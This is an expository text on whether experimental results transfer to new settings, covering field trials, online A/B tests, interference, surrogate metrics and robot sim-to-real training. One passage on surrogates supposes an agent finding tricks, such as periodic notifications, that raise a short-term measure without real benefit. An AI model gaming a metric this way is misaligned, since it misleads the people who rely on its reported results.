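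Conditions for generalizing to new sites were unusually good. The letters were nearly the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. The first ten sites were spread across the country and included 508,000 households. Allcott used them to predict the average saving at the other 101, after adjusting for how often the letters arrived. He tried to correct for differences between households in two standard ways, by reweighting the early households so that their average characteristics matched those at the later sites, and by fitting a straight-line relationship between each characteristic and the saving.

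| | Average saving in electricity |
|---|---|
| First ten sites | about 1.7% |
| Predicted for the later sites by reweighting | about 1.7% |
| Predicted for the later sites by the straight-line method | about 1.9% |
| Actual saving at the later sites | 1.26% |

The straight-line correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Households with electric heating had saved about one percentage point more at the early sites, and these households were three times as common at the later sites, so the method predicted larger savings there. Nationwide, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The method's predictions for individual sites also showed no correlation with the actual savings.

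Allcott calls the cause site-selection bias. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that it worked, and their customers responded less. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and later extended the programme to everyone else. On average, each additional site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. There is little sign that the company picked places where it expected large savings. Its founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten and had little idea how results would differ.

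One selection node belongs on customers' concern for the environment and another on how much electricity they use. A careful analyst might have guessed the first. Anyone who knew how utilities choose customers could have placed the second, as Allcott points out. But even with data from all 111 sites, the utilities' recorded characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time. Nobody could have predicted the causes of the rest, and Allcott could not identify them even afterwards. The unexplained part requires a selection node on the saving itself, and with a node there no transport formula exists.

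Ten replications therefore didn't protect against error, because all ten came from the same kind of volunteer. Statistical correction also requires early sites that resemble the later ones, but 61 of the 101 later sites belonged to utilities unlike any of the first ten in the characteristics that predicted early adoption. Allcott found that sites drawn at random from the 111 gave a more accurate average than the same number taken in the order they joined. Correcting for site characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites, it improved the estimate, but random selection still did better.

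The same bias appears in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and they admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials reported success, use of the operation nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. Anyone who read the trials' entry rules could have known in advance to place the selection node on deaths from surgery.

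Allcott's results also support the defenders of trials against economists who propose giving up randomization to study more typical sites. Allcott estimated savings without a control group, by comparing households before and after the letters began. Trial results from other sites predicted a site's savings more accurately than this kind of estimate from the site itself. At least for this programme, a biased choice of sites caused less error than confounding.

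### The same contract from a charity and from a government

Opower's letters hardly changed from site to site, but most programmes depend on who carries them out. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested this. Earlier trials, including one in western Kenya, had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost much less than permanent staff, and schools can choose not to renew a bad teacher's contract. The Kenyan government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers.

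The trial covered 192 state primary schools in all eight provinces. A third received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, a third received one on an identical contract through the Ministry of Education, and a third received none. After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools with no extra teacher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

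The gap is less certain than these numbers make it appear. The ministry's schools happened to have higher scores at the start, and both figures are adjusted for that. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, so the difference nearly disappears. If the two arms were equally good, a difference as large as the adjusted one would arise by chance about 9% of the time, or about 4% under a second method of adjustment. Bold and colleagues checked for tampering and measurement errors and found no serious problem, so adjusting seems right. Still, the trial is only moderate evidence for a gap, and the size of the gap is very uncertain.

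The two groups of schools put teachers in the right classes about equally often, and differences between the teachers explained little. Bold and colleagues point to politics and administration instead. The national teachers' union fought the government's plan and demanded permanent jobs, which the 18,000 teachers won in September 2011, shortly before the trial ended. Teachers employed by the ministry might reasonably have concluded that keeping their jobs depended little on how well their pupils learned. The ministry also paid salaries later and made fewer monitoring visits, though only the late pay was associated with smaller gains. Bold and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative.

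If they are right, the causal chain runs from the contract to the teacher's belief that good work will be rewarded, then to effort, and then to learning. The selection node is on the belief, where the biomarker was in the earlier drug example, so the transport formula requires data on how beliefs respond to the contract when the government offers it. Bold and colleagues included a ministry arm because they suspected in advance that government control would weaken the incentives. That suspicion was enough to place the node, but they could calculate its consequences only if the ministry offered some contracts, because no number of trials run by charities would have provided the data.

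Their trial tested the national programme and could also have improved it. Gains reached about 0.4 standard deviations where teachers received the higher of two salaries and parents on the school committee were trained to supervise them. Few schools tried that combination, so the figure is imprecise. The government hired its 18,000 teachers four months after the trial began and did not adopt the features that worked best.

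### When the programme reaches the wrong person

Cartwright and Hardie's best-known case concerns child nutrition. In the 1980s, a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave extra food to malnourished young children and to pregnant women, and taught mothers how to feed their families better. Malnutrition fell. Bangladesh copied the approach in the 1990s, but evaluators found little effect.

The Bangladesh project also taught mothers, but in much of the countryside men did the shopping, and where several generations lived together the mother-in-law often decided who ate what. Some families also replaced ordinary meals with the extra food. The Tamil Nadu diagram has an arrow from the mother's knowledge to the child's diet, but in many Bangladeshi households that arrow was weak or missing. The selection node therefore belongs on the child's diet.

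Anyone could have placed this node without a trial or statistics by asking a few families which members bought and served the food. The answers would also have suggested a remedy. Cartwright and Hardie argue that the two places shared a more general causal principle: a child eats better when the people who control the food know more about nutrition. A planner in Bangladesh who applied that principle would have taught fathers and grandmothers too. However, the evidence from Tamil Nadu did not come from a randomized trial, so part of the disappointment may have come from overestimating the first project's success.

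A programme can also add nothing in a new place because people there already have something similar. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a package for very poor families that combined livestock or another productive asset with training, health services and help with daily expenses. It had largely positive and lasting effects in five of six countries, but not in Honduras, where the programme's chickens died. A separate trial in South India found no effect because, Deaton and Cartwright report, the control group had access to much the same benefits. The selection node here marks what families receive without the programme, which officials could have found out before the trial began.

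### When everyone gets the treatment

Expanding a treatment from a trial to a whole country can reverse its effect even when the people, the place and the organisation stay the same. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa farmers' harvests. Suppose the harvests grow by 10%. The farmers in the trial are too few to affect the world price, so their revenue also grows by 10%. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price must fall until buyers take the extra cocoa. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by only about 0.5%, a 10% larger harvest lowers the price by about 17% and total revenue by about 9%.

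The trial gave no information about how far the cocoa price would fall at full scale, because the price didn't change during the trial. In a causal diagram, the price depends on what all farmers do, so it would be different at full scale. An economist could place the selection node on the price before planting began, and could even estimate the fall from market records. The economist could then combine the effect on harvests from the trial with the effect on prices from the records, much as a transport formula combines two sources.

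Other effects of scale are harder to calculate. A voucher for private school may help the child who gets it, but vouchers for everyone could lower the quality of the schools attended by the children who don't switch. Researchers would learn little about that effect from records from when few children had vouchers.

### Corrections that use more than the trial

Allcott's two corrections failed partly because they used only household characteristics. Other researchers have tried to add information about how programs are delivered or why people act as they do.

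*Implementation Matters* (2023) combines trials of targeted instruction, in which schools group pupils by what they can already do instead of by age. The share of pupils who received the teaching ranged from around 10% to over 80% across studies. If the teaching raises a pupil's score by 0.4 standard deviations, the average effect over everyone in the programme will be 0.04 where 10% received it and 0.32 where 80% did. The mechanism of learning is the same in both cases, even though the results look contradictory. Dividing each result by the share of pupils who received the teaching gives 0.4 in both.

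This moves the selection node from learning to participation, where it is less of a problem. A planner can keep the 0.4 and estimate participation locally, perhaps from similar programmes or a short pilot. The division is valid only if the programme doesn't affect pupils who never receive the teaching. Using the 0.4 in a new place also assumes that participants there would benefit as much as earlier participants did. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, if the keenest pupils join first, the effect on participants will shrink as participation grows.

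Economic theory can sometimes help predict the effect of a policy that hasn't been tried. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, whose work Deaton and Cartwright discuss, studied a Mexican programme that paid parents for keeping their children in school. They treated the payment as a cut in what a child could earn by working, combined with a rise in the parents' income. They then used families' responses to ordinary differences in wages and income to predict the effect of a payment nobody had yet offered. Their prediction partly matched the results of the programme's randomized trial. The method assumes that parents treat a school payment like a change in wages, but psychologists and economists know many cases where people respond differently to choices that are equivalent on paper.

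Theory can also help predict the effect of a permanent policy from a temporary trial. In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment gave American families insurance that covered different shares of their medical bills, to see how price affected their use of care. Families with cheap care knew it would end, so they had a reason to bring treatment forward. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked out how to correct for this. Suppose cheap care during the trial leads to 2 extra doctor visits per person, followed by 0.5 fewer visits afterwards. The standard theory of consumer choice implies that the effect is the same in both directions, so making care cheap after the trial would reduce visits during it by 0.5. If care became cheap permanently, visits during the trial period would therefore rise by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per person.

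Arrow could place the selection node before seeing any results because everyone knew that the trial was temporary and that people plan ahead. Evidence from the experiment later suggested that short-run and long-run responses differed little, so the correction was small. The experiment also found that spending on care fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% rise in what patients paid, and analysts have since used that figure as if it held everywhere. Deaton and Cartwright cite later work that failed to reproduce it and questioned whether even the original data firmly supported it.

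## Experiments on online platforms

A large website finishes thousands of experiments in the years a government may wait for the result of one trial. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

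In an A/B test, a platform shows a new version of something to a random share of visitors, usually selected by account or browser, and compares their average results with everyone else's. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reordered property listings for some users. Over a month in spring 2026, with more than 200,000 recommendations, clicks rose by 5.3% and users scheduled more property visits.

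To extend the result of an A/B test to all customers, a company has to assume that each customer's behaviour doesn't depend on which version other people see, as Wang explains for eBay in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*. It must also assume that the effect will last. Applying the result in a different setting requires further assumptions.

### Systems that keep testing

Many platforms run programs that experiment continually. A recommender chooses what each user sees next, records whether the user clicks, and updates its predictions. An advertising bandit does the same with advertisements and shows the successful ones more often. The data from these programs are free of confounding if the programs log the information used to make each choice. However, a bandit soon stops showing advertisements that do badly at first, so it collects little more data about them.

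A program that keeps learning is also harder to test. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a bandit algorithm changes during an experiment even if no engineer changes it. If the old and new versions learn from each other's users, the two groups are no longer separate, but if engineers keep the data apart, each version learns from less data than it would after launch.

Engineers have usually decided which versions to test. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a language-model agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The agent searches its notes on past experiments, which it sorts by part of the app, stage of the recommendation process and goal. It then proposes a change, tests it on 10% of real traffic and compares the result with those of related versions. Each version's score is the sum of its gains on the main sales measures minus a penalty for harm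 to other measures, such as watch time. The agent uses the scores to choose its next proposal and adds the lessons to its notes. Human experts can block proposals that endanger the system but don't edit them.

In five rounds over eight days, the agent's proposals raised the value of sales by 1.1%, 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.3% and 4.8%. Human experts had needed ten rounds and 14 days to reach 2.7%. The confidence intervals run from 2.4% to 7.3% for the agent's last version and from −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts', so chance could easily explain the difference between the two results. The agent's last version clearly raised sales during its test, but that test lasted only two days.

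The agent also reuses lessons from one part of the app in another. In two of the three parts, about half of its proposals drew on experiments from elsewhere in the app. Another language model rated these proposals far higher than ones the agent's underlying model made without notes. Jiang and colleagues did not compare them with proposals based only on notes from the same part of the app, so it is unclear how much the lessons from elsewhere contributed. Transfer within one app is relatively easy because the company and its software stay the same.

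### When treated users affect untreated ones

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured interference on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. The company wanted to know how a higher fee for hosts would affect bookings. If a host passes the fee on, some travellers will instead book a nearby home whose host still pays the old fee. This moves bookings from the treated group to the control group without changing Airbnb's total, so the test exaggerates how much the fee reduces bookings.

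To measure how much a home-by-home test overstates the effect of a fee, Holtz and colleagues grouped similar homes into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee home by home. In the rest, they assigned the same fee to every home in a cluster, so most of a home's competitors paid the same fee. The home-by-home test showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Randomizing whole clusters removed 19.76% of that loss, leaving about 0.277. The true bias is probably larger, because travellers also compare homes in different clusters. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier studies of online marketplaces in which simple tests overstated effects by up to 100%.

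Interference can even reverse a decision, as Dhaouadi, Johari and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference in Online Platforms*, prove for prices. Suppose a booking site sells rooms that cost it 50 each, and it considers raising the price from 100 to 110. It tries the higher price on a random half of its rooms:

| | Sales per 1,000 rooms | Profit per 1,000 rooms |
|---|---|---|
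| Every room at 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Every room at 110 | 90 | 5,400 |
| In the test, rooms at 110 | 82 | 4,920 |
| In the test, rooms at 100 | 108 | 5,400 |

Raising every price would add 400 to profit, but the test shows a loss of 480, because customers who would have paid 110 found a similar room at 100. *Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023), another version of the paper, shows that splitting the rooms equally between the two prices makes it possible to remove the bias. The cheaper rooms gained 8 sales because the others had become more expensive. By symmetry, the expensive rooms would gain 8 sales if the cheaper ones went up too, which gives the correct figure of 90 sales.

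Adding a selection node doesn't solve this problem. The diagrams used so far describe one unit at a time, so a room's sales depend only on its own price. Here they also depend on the price of every other room. An analyst can redraw the diagram with the whole market as the unit and the share of rooms priced at 110 as the action. But the test then provides only one observation, of a market with half its rooms at 110, and the site needs the result for a market with all of them at 110. The cocoa farmers had the same problem when a trial on a few farms left the world price unchanged.

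Platforms try to remedy this by creating units that are separate. Besides using clusters, a platform can switch a whole market back and forth between versions. Holtz and colleagues note that this works badly on Airbnb, where guests may visit the site for days or weeks before booking and see both versions. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) finds conditions under which randomizing the scarcer side of a market removes most of the bias. For example, if a city has too few drivers, nearly every driver gets a passenger under either version, so treated drivers take little from the others. But treated passengers can take drivers from untreated ones even if the total number of rides hardly changes.

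In *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026) randomize both buyers and sellers. They compare fully treated buyer-seller pairs with fully untreated ones, and use pairs with only one side treated to correct for interference. In their simplified model of a market, this estimate is too low and the standard one is too high, so the true effect lies between them. If a change looks beneficial under both estimates, a platform could adopt it without knowing the exact size of the effect.

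### Advertisements that reach different people

When an advertiser compares two advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, Meta randomly decides which of the two each user is eligible to see. An auction then determines whether the user sees it, based partly on the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how the user will respond. If the system predicts that one advertisement will appeal to younger people and the other to older people, the two reach different audiences, which researchers call divergent delivery.

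Suppose advertisement A persuades 4% of younger viewers and 2% of older ones, while B persuades 5% and 2.5%. B is better for everyone. But if 80% of A's viewers are younger and only 20% of B's are, then

```
A:  0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2%   = 3.6%
B:  0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3.0%
```

and A wins the test. On a poster that younger and older people see equally often, B would persuade 3.75% and A only 3%.

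Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 such tests. They compared the two audiences in each test on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Only 0.16% of the differences were that large in 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withholds it. A Lift test therefore gives a valid estimate of a campaign's effect, but only on the people Meta's system selected.

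Four of the five authors worked for Meta, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser who will keep using Meta's system wants to know how each advertisement performs with the audience that the system finds for it. That is a fair defence for those advertisers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which message is more persuasive. Some marketing researchers think these tests cannot isolate the effect of a message, but Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in 20 tests where the advertiser had matched every setting and limited the system's choices, or in one they designed themselves. Only three of the original 181,890 tests were set up this way.

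A selection diagram can express this problem with a selection node that points at the audience. The poster's designer can reweight the results by age, as the New York officials did, but this works only if age accounts for every relevant difference between the audiences. Meta's public testing tool gives advertisers the age and gender of each audience, but its delivery system summarizes each user in 72 numbers.

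### Early results and lasting ones

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a novelty effect, in which users may try a new feature only because it is new. In a primacy effect, users need time to get used to a feature, so its effect grows. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of each. When Pinterest added badges to prompt people to open its app, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

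Most platforms can't wait a year for results, so they use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term result. The simplest is an early reading of the same result, such as visits in the first two weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked this method at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But among changes with a clear benefit at day 63, the early data identified only 65% to 79%. The overall agreement rate can make a surrogate look better than it is, because it also counts agreement on changes that do nothing.

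Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Microsoft researchers looked for a significant result that had later become significant in the other direction and found none. The known exceptions mostly involve the quality of what users see. When Facebook removed some of its ranking penalties for clickbait and similar content, the affected users viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the comparison group.

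Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic evidence is scarce. Platforms usually stop tests with very bad early results, so nobody learns how those effects would have developed. Still, many platforms have independently found that early effects rarely reverse. An agent can reasonably expect an early gain from a routine change to last in some form, but should be more doubtful if the change makes the content worse.

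In a causal diagram, a surrogate occupies the same position as the biomarker in the earlier drug example. It predicts the long-term result if the whole effect passes through it and no selection node points at that result. One workshop participant described how a platform can break the link between the surrogate and the long-term result. Suppose users who visit on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. A platform that sends everyone a notification every seventh day will get more visits on day 7 without giving anyone a better reason to stay. An agent that searches for whatever raises a two-day measure is especially likely to find tricks like this.

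Short tests also miss many infrequent visitors. A one-week experiment includes everyone who visits daily but only about a quarter of those who visit once a month. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the theory of transportability could help correct for this. The platform can reweight the results if frequent and occasional visitors differ only in ways it records, but it has no results to reweight for people who never visited during the test.

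### The 2020 election experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

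The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during that time, partly to make unreliable news less visible after the vote. These changes altered the algorithmic feed used as the control condition. Using separate data from Meta, the researchers found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

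A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for about half of the algorithm's reported advantage. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed in the study had 59.1. If the emergency changes had reduced that figure by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have had 59.1/0.76, or about 78 units. Its advantage would then be 22%, rather than the reported 41%. This correction could be too large, since the changes came more than a month into the experiment, or too small, since the election may have brought a surge of false claims that hid part of their effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. The criticism therefore casts serious doubt on the size of the advantage, but less doubt on whether it existed.

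Facebook returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the results to other algorithms. They said their overall conclusions stood, and that their paper had acknowledged that a different algorithm might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

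*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and criticizes industry control of such research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who worked on the study, reject the claim that they let Meta control how they coded their variables. The critics are right that the papers should have mentioned that the algorithm changed during the study, because a general caveat about other algorithms is not much use to readers who don't know about the change.

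A selection diagram can also represent this problem, with a selection node on the mechanism that decides what the algorithmic feed contains. Meta could measure the ordinary feed's content directly and correct the figures for exposure. But the company controls both the mechanism and the records, and Bagchi and colleagues say the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes happened or what they did.

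### Users who adapt to the algorithm

People also learn how a platform responds to them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes users who avoid clicking on a video they would like to watch because they don't want to be shown more like it. Their clicks reflect both their tastes and their beliefs about the algorithm. They might choose differently if they believed that nobody was tracking them.

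Other adaptations outlast the policy that caused them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to keep to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without the cooperation of X (formerly Twitter). Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. It also made these users 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those who already used it.

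Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people still follow the accounts they found through the algorithm, so the chronological feed keeps showing them similar posts. This could also explain why switching off Meta's algorithm in 2020 had no measurable effect on attitudes. An experiment that switches an algorithm off after years of use can't show what would have happened without it. But users had chosen their own feeds before the X experiment, and the 24% who had chosen the chronological one may be easier to influence. Under either explanation, a selection diagram for the effect of a feed has to include what users saw and whom they followed before the experiment.

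The result also depends on what the experimenter changes. Neither switch in the X experiment significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 users of X in which moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in their feeds did change such hostility. "The effect of the algorithm" can therefore refer to the effects of several different changes, and evidence about one may be of little use in predicting the effect of another.

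### Persuading, pricing and organizing elsewhere

An agent that has learned to persuade people on a platform knows which messages worked on the audience the delivery system selected. It can reuse a message in a letter or a speech with some confidence if a test with a no-message control group showed an effect and the new audience resembles the old one. To find out which of two messages is better, it needs a test in which both reached the same kinds of people. It also needs evidence about the outcome it is meant to achieve. On the property site, scheduled visits are better evidence of interest than clicks, but a visit may not lead to a sale. In the X experiment, people's opinions on current issues changed but their party loyalties did not, so a real change of opinion may not change how someone votes.

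The direction of a price change's effect usually carries over, because people buy less of most things when they cost more. The size depends on how easily buyers can find an alternative and on which other sellers change their prices. In the booking example, rooms at 110 sold 18% less when half of the rooms stayed at 100, but only 10% less when every room went up. A hotel that raises its price alone should expect to lose at least 18% of its sales if its guests compare rooms as easily as the site's users do, while a city that taxes every hotel should expect a drop nearer to 10%. The 18% figure from the test is therefore misleading for the platform but closer to what a single seller needs.

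Organizing people is the hardest of the three to learn from ordinary A/B tests, because whether one person joins often depends on who else does. Holtz and colleagues note that in social networks, unlike in marketplaces, an effect on one person usually spreads to others in the same direction, so a test can understate it. Suppose an agent invites a random half of a town to a meeting, and 10% of those invited come, along with 4% of the others, who heard about it from friends. The test would measure an effect of 6 points. If everyone were invited and word of mouth added another 4 points, 14% would come. A test can also overstate the effect, since clicking "I'll attend" takes less effort than turning up, and a campaign that relies on word of mouth may fail in a town where people hardly know their neighbours. An agent could learn more by inviting everyone in some randomly chosen towns and nobody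 in others, then counting how many people arrive.

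## From simulators and games to physical robots

Roboticists can run exactly the same policy hundreds of times in both the source and the target and compare the results, which platforms and governments rarely can. Putting a cup back where it started takes seconds, and one trial hardly affects the next. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. Physical control is therefore the best-tested case of transfer, though the testing is uneven. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on robots that reuse earlier learning. In 145 papers the comparison isolated the effect of whatever the robot reused, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications.

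Researchers measure the sim-to-real gap in two ways. Most compare a policy's success rate in simulation with its success rate in reality. Theorists instead measure the policy's regret, which is how much worse it performs in reality than the best possible policy. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time in both simulation and reality has no gap by the first measure, but its regret is 45 percentage points if the best possible policy would succeed 95% of the time in reality.

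### Training in many versions of the world

Domain randomization starts with a simulator that engineers have made as realistic as they can. They list the settings they are unsure of, such as friction, mass, motor delay and camera position, and choose a range for each. At the start of every practice run, the program draws new values from these ranges. The policy acts without being told the values, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. After many runs, the engineers put the policy on the real robot, often with no further training. If ξ stands for the settings, p(ξ) for the distribution they come from and V(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π under those settings, training looks for the policy that maximizes

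```
E[ V(π, ξ) ],   with ξ drawn from p(ξ)
```

Consider a robot that must push boxes to a line on a table. It doesn't know whether the table is slippery or rough:

| | Slippery table | Rough table |
|---|---|---|
| Light push | 100% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Medium push | 60% succeed | 60% succeed |
| Hard push | 0% succeed | 100% succeed |

A policy trained only on a slippery table uses light pushes and fails completely on a rough one. If the table varies during training, a policy without memory does best with medium pushes, which fail 40% of the time on either table. A policy with memory can push lightly once, see what happens, and then use the right push every time, so it loses at most one box.

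In a selection diagram, a selection node points at friction. The methods in earlier sections would measure the real friction and recompute the best push. Domain randomization instead varies friction during training to find a policy that works at every value tried. If a policy had low regret under every such change, the theorems on adaptable agents would imply that it contained a causal model of the simulator. But engineers must vary every mechanism that has a selection node, over a range that includes the real value. They can't vary a mechanism that the simulator lacks, like the rival missing from the simulated shop. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of contact effects, which no range covers if the simulator omits them.

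### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained this way can do well in reality without any real data. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward across the set. If the robot acts for H steps, its regret in reality is at most proportional to

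```
D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )
```

where D limits how many steps, on average, the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Leaving the logarithm aside, a task four times as long at most doubles the total loss, so the limit on the loss per step halves. When some action has clearly different results in each pair of worlds, the total loss barely grows with the length of the task.

The proof begins with a simple policy that experiments until it has identified which world it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C in any of the M worlds. The trained policy has the best average reward, so its losses over all M worlds add up to at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world alone is also at most M × C. In the box example, C is one box and M is 2, so the trained policy loses at most two boxes however many it pushes.

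With a continuous range of settings, the limit is roughly C divided by the probability that a random draw comes close to reality. If one draw in a hundred comes close, the limit is 100 × C. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include reality but weakens the guarantee, so engineers can't simply randomize everything as much as possible.

The guarantee also requires memory and recoverable mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that without a limit on D, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is as fast as any policy's loss can grow. For example, a robot that falls down a staircase may learn from the fall which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds of this kind also assume a finite number of actions, whereas most robot motors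 accept a continuous range of commands.

### A robot hand and a racing drone

The early successes combined randomization with a better simulator. He and Xu recount that in 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera angles, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Tan and colleagues found that they had to model a four-legged robot's motors more accurately before it would walk, because randomizing the simulated physics was not enough.

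*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to make the turns without dropping the cube. The training program randomized the simulator's settings and automatically widened their ranges as the policy improved. The policy had a memory, and the researchers found clear signs that it was learning about the real cube while handling it, as the theory would later suggest it should. But the researchers had also corrected the simulator, which bent two finger joints together when in the real hand one bends before the other. Adding a simulated tendon and fitting it to measurements of the real hand improved performance significantly, so the result isn't evidence that randomization alone is enough.

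In 2023 a drone called Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in simulation, flew it on the real track, and recorded where its position estimates and movements differed from the simulated ones. They added these differences to the simulator and continued training. Swift lost two races because it was slower than the human pilot and eight because of collisions. But the corrections came from the same track and drone as the races, and Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed.

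### Results from 2024 to 2026

Robots trained in simulation can now do much more than before. He and Xu describe a humanoid that walked outdoors in 2024 without real-world training, using its recent movements to adapt to disturbances. Language models can choose the ranges for randomizing simulation parameters about as well as human engineers. Touch and soft materials remain difficult because simulators model contact poorly and camera images don't show how stiff a cloth is. For cloth, changing what is transferred from simulation, for example from a complete policy to a single flinging movement, has helped more than increasing the randomization.

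Jin and colleagues tested robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the model on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks. Without randomization, it succeeded in about 7% of real trials on average. Varying the lighting raised this to 13%, varying the background to 15%, and varying the table height to 27%. Varying all five factors raised it to 38%. Varying the table height probably helped most because it changes the movement that a given image calls for, so the model had to learn how the movement depends on the image.

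A second version of the model also practised by trial and error in a randomized simulator. It achieved the best results in the study, but its simulated success was a poor guide to its real success:

| Task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 87% | 51.4% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 72% | 16.2% |
| Stack two bowls | 68% | 64.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 67% | 30.8% |
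| Press a bell | 60% | 50.8% |
| Average | 70.8% | 42.8% |

The simulated tests were meant to be demanding, with conditions absent from training, but the hammer task still ranked second in simulation and last in reality. A developer who used these tests to decide which skill to release first would have chosen badly.

Adding real demonstrations to the simulated ones can close much of the gap. In a study that *Physical AI* describes, mixing the two raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that the simulated data in such a mixture doesn't have to match reality perfectly to be useful.

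### Measuring the real system first

System identification is the main alternative to randomization. Engineers move the real robot, record what happens, and choose the simulator settings that best reproduce the recordings. This requires a few experiments on the real robot, but they test single mechanisms rather than the plan.

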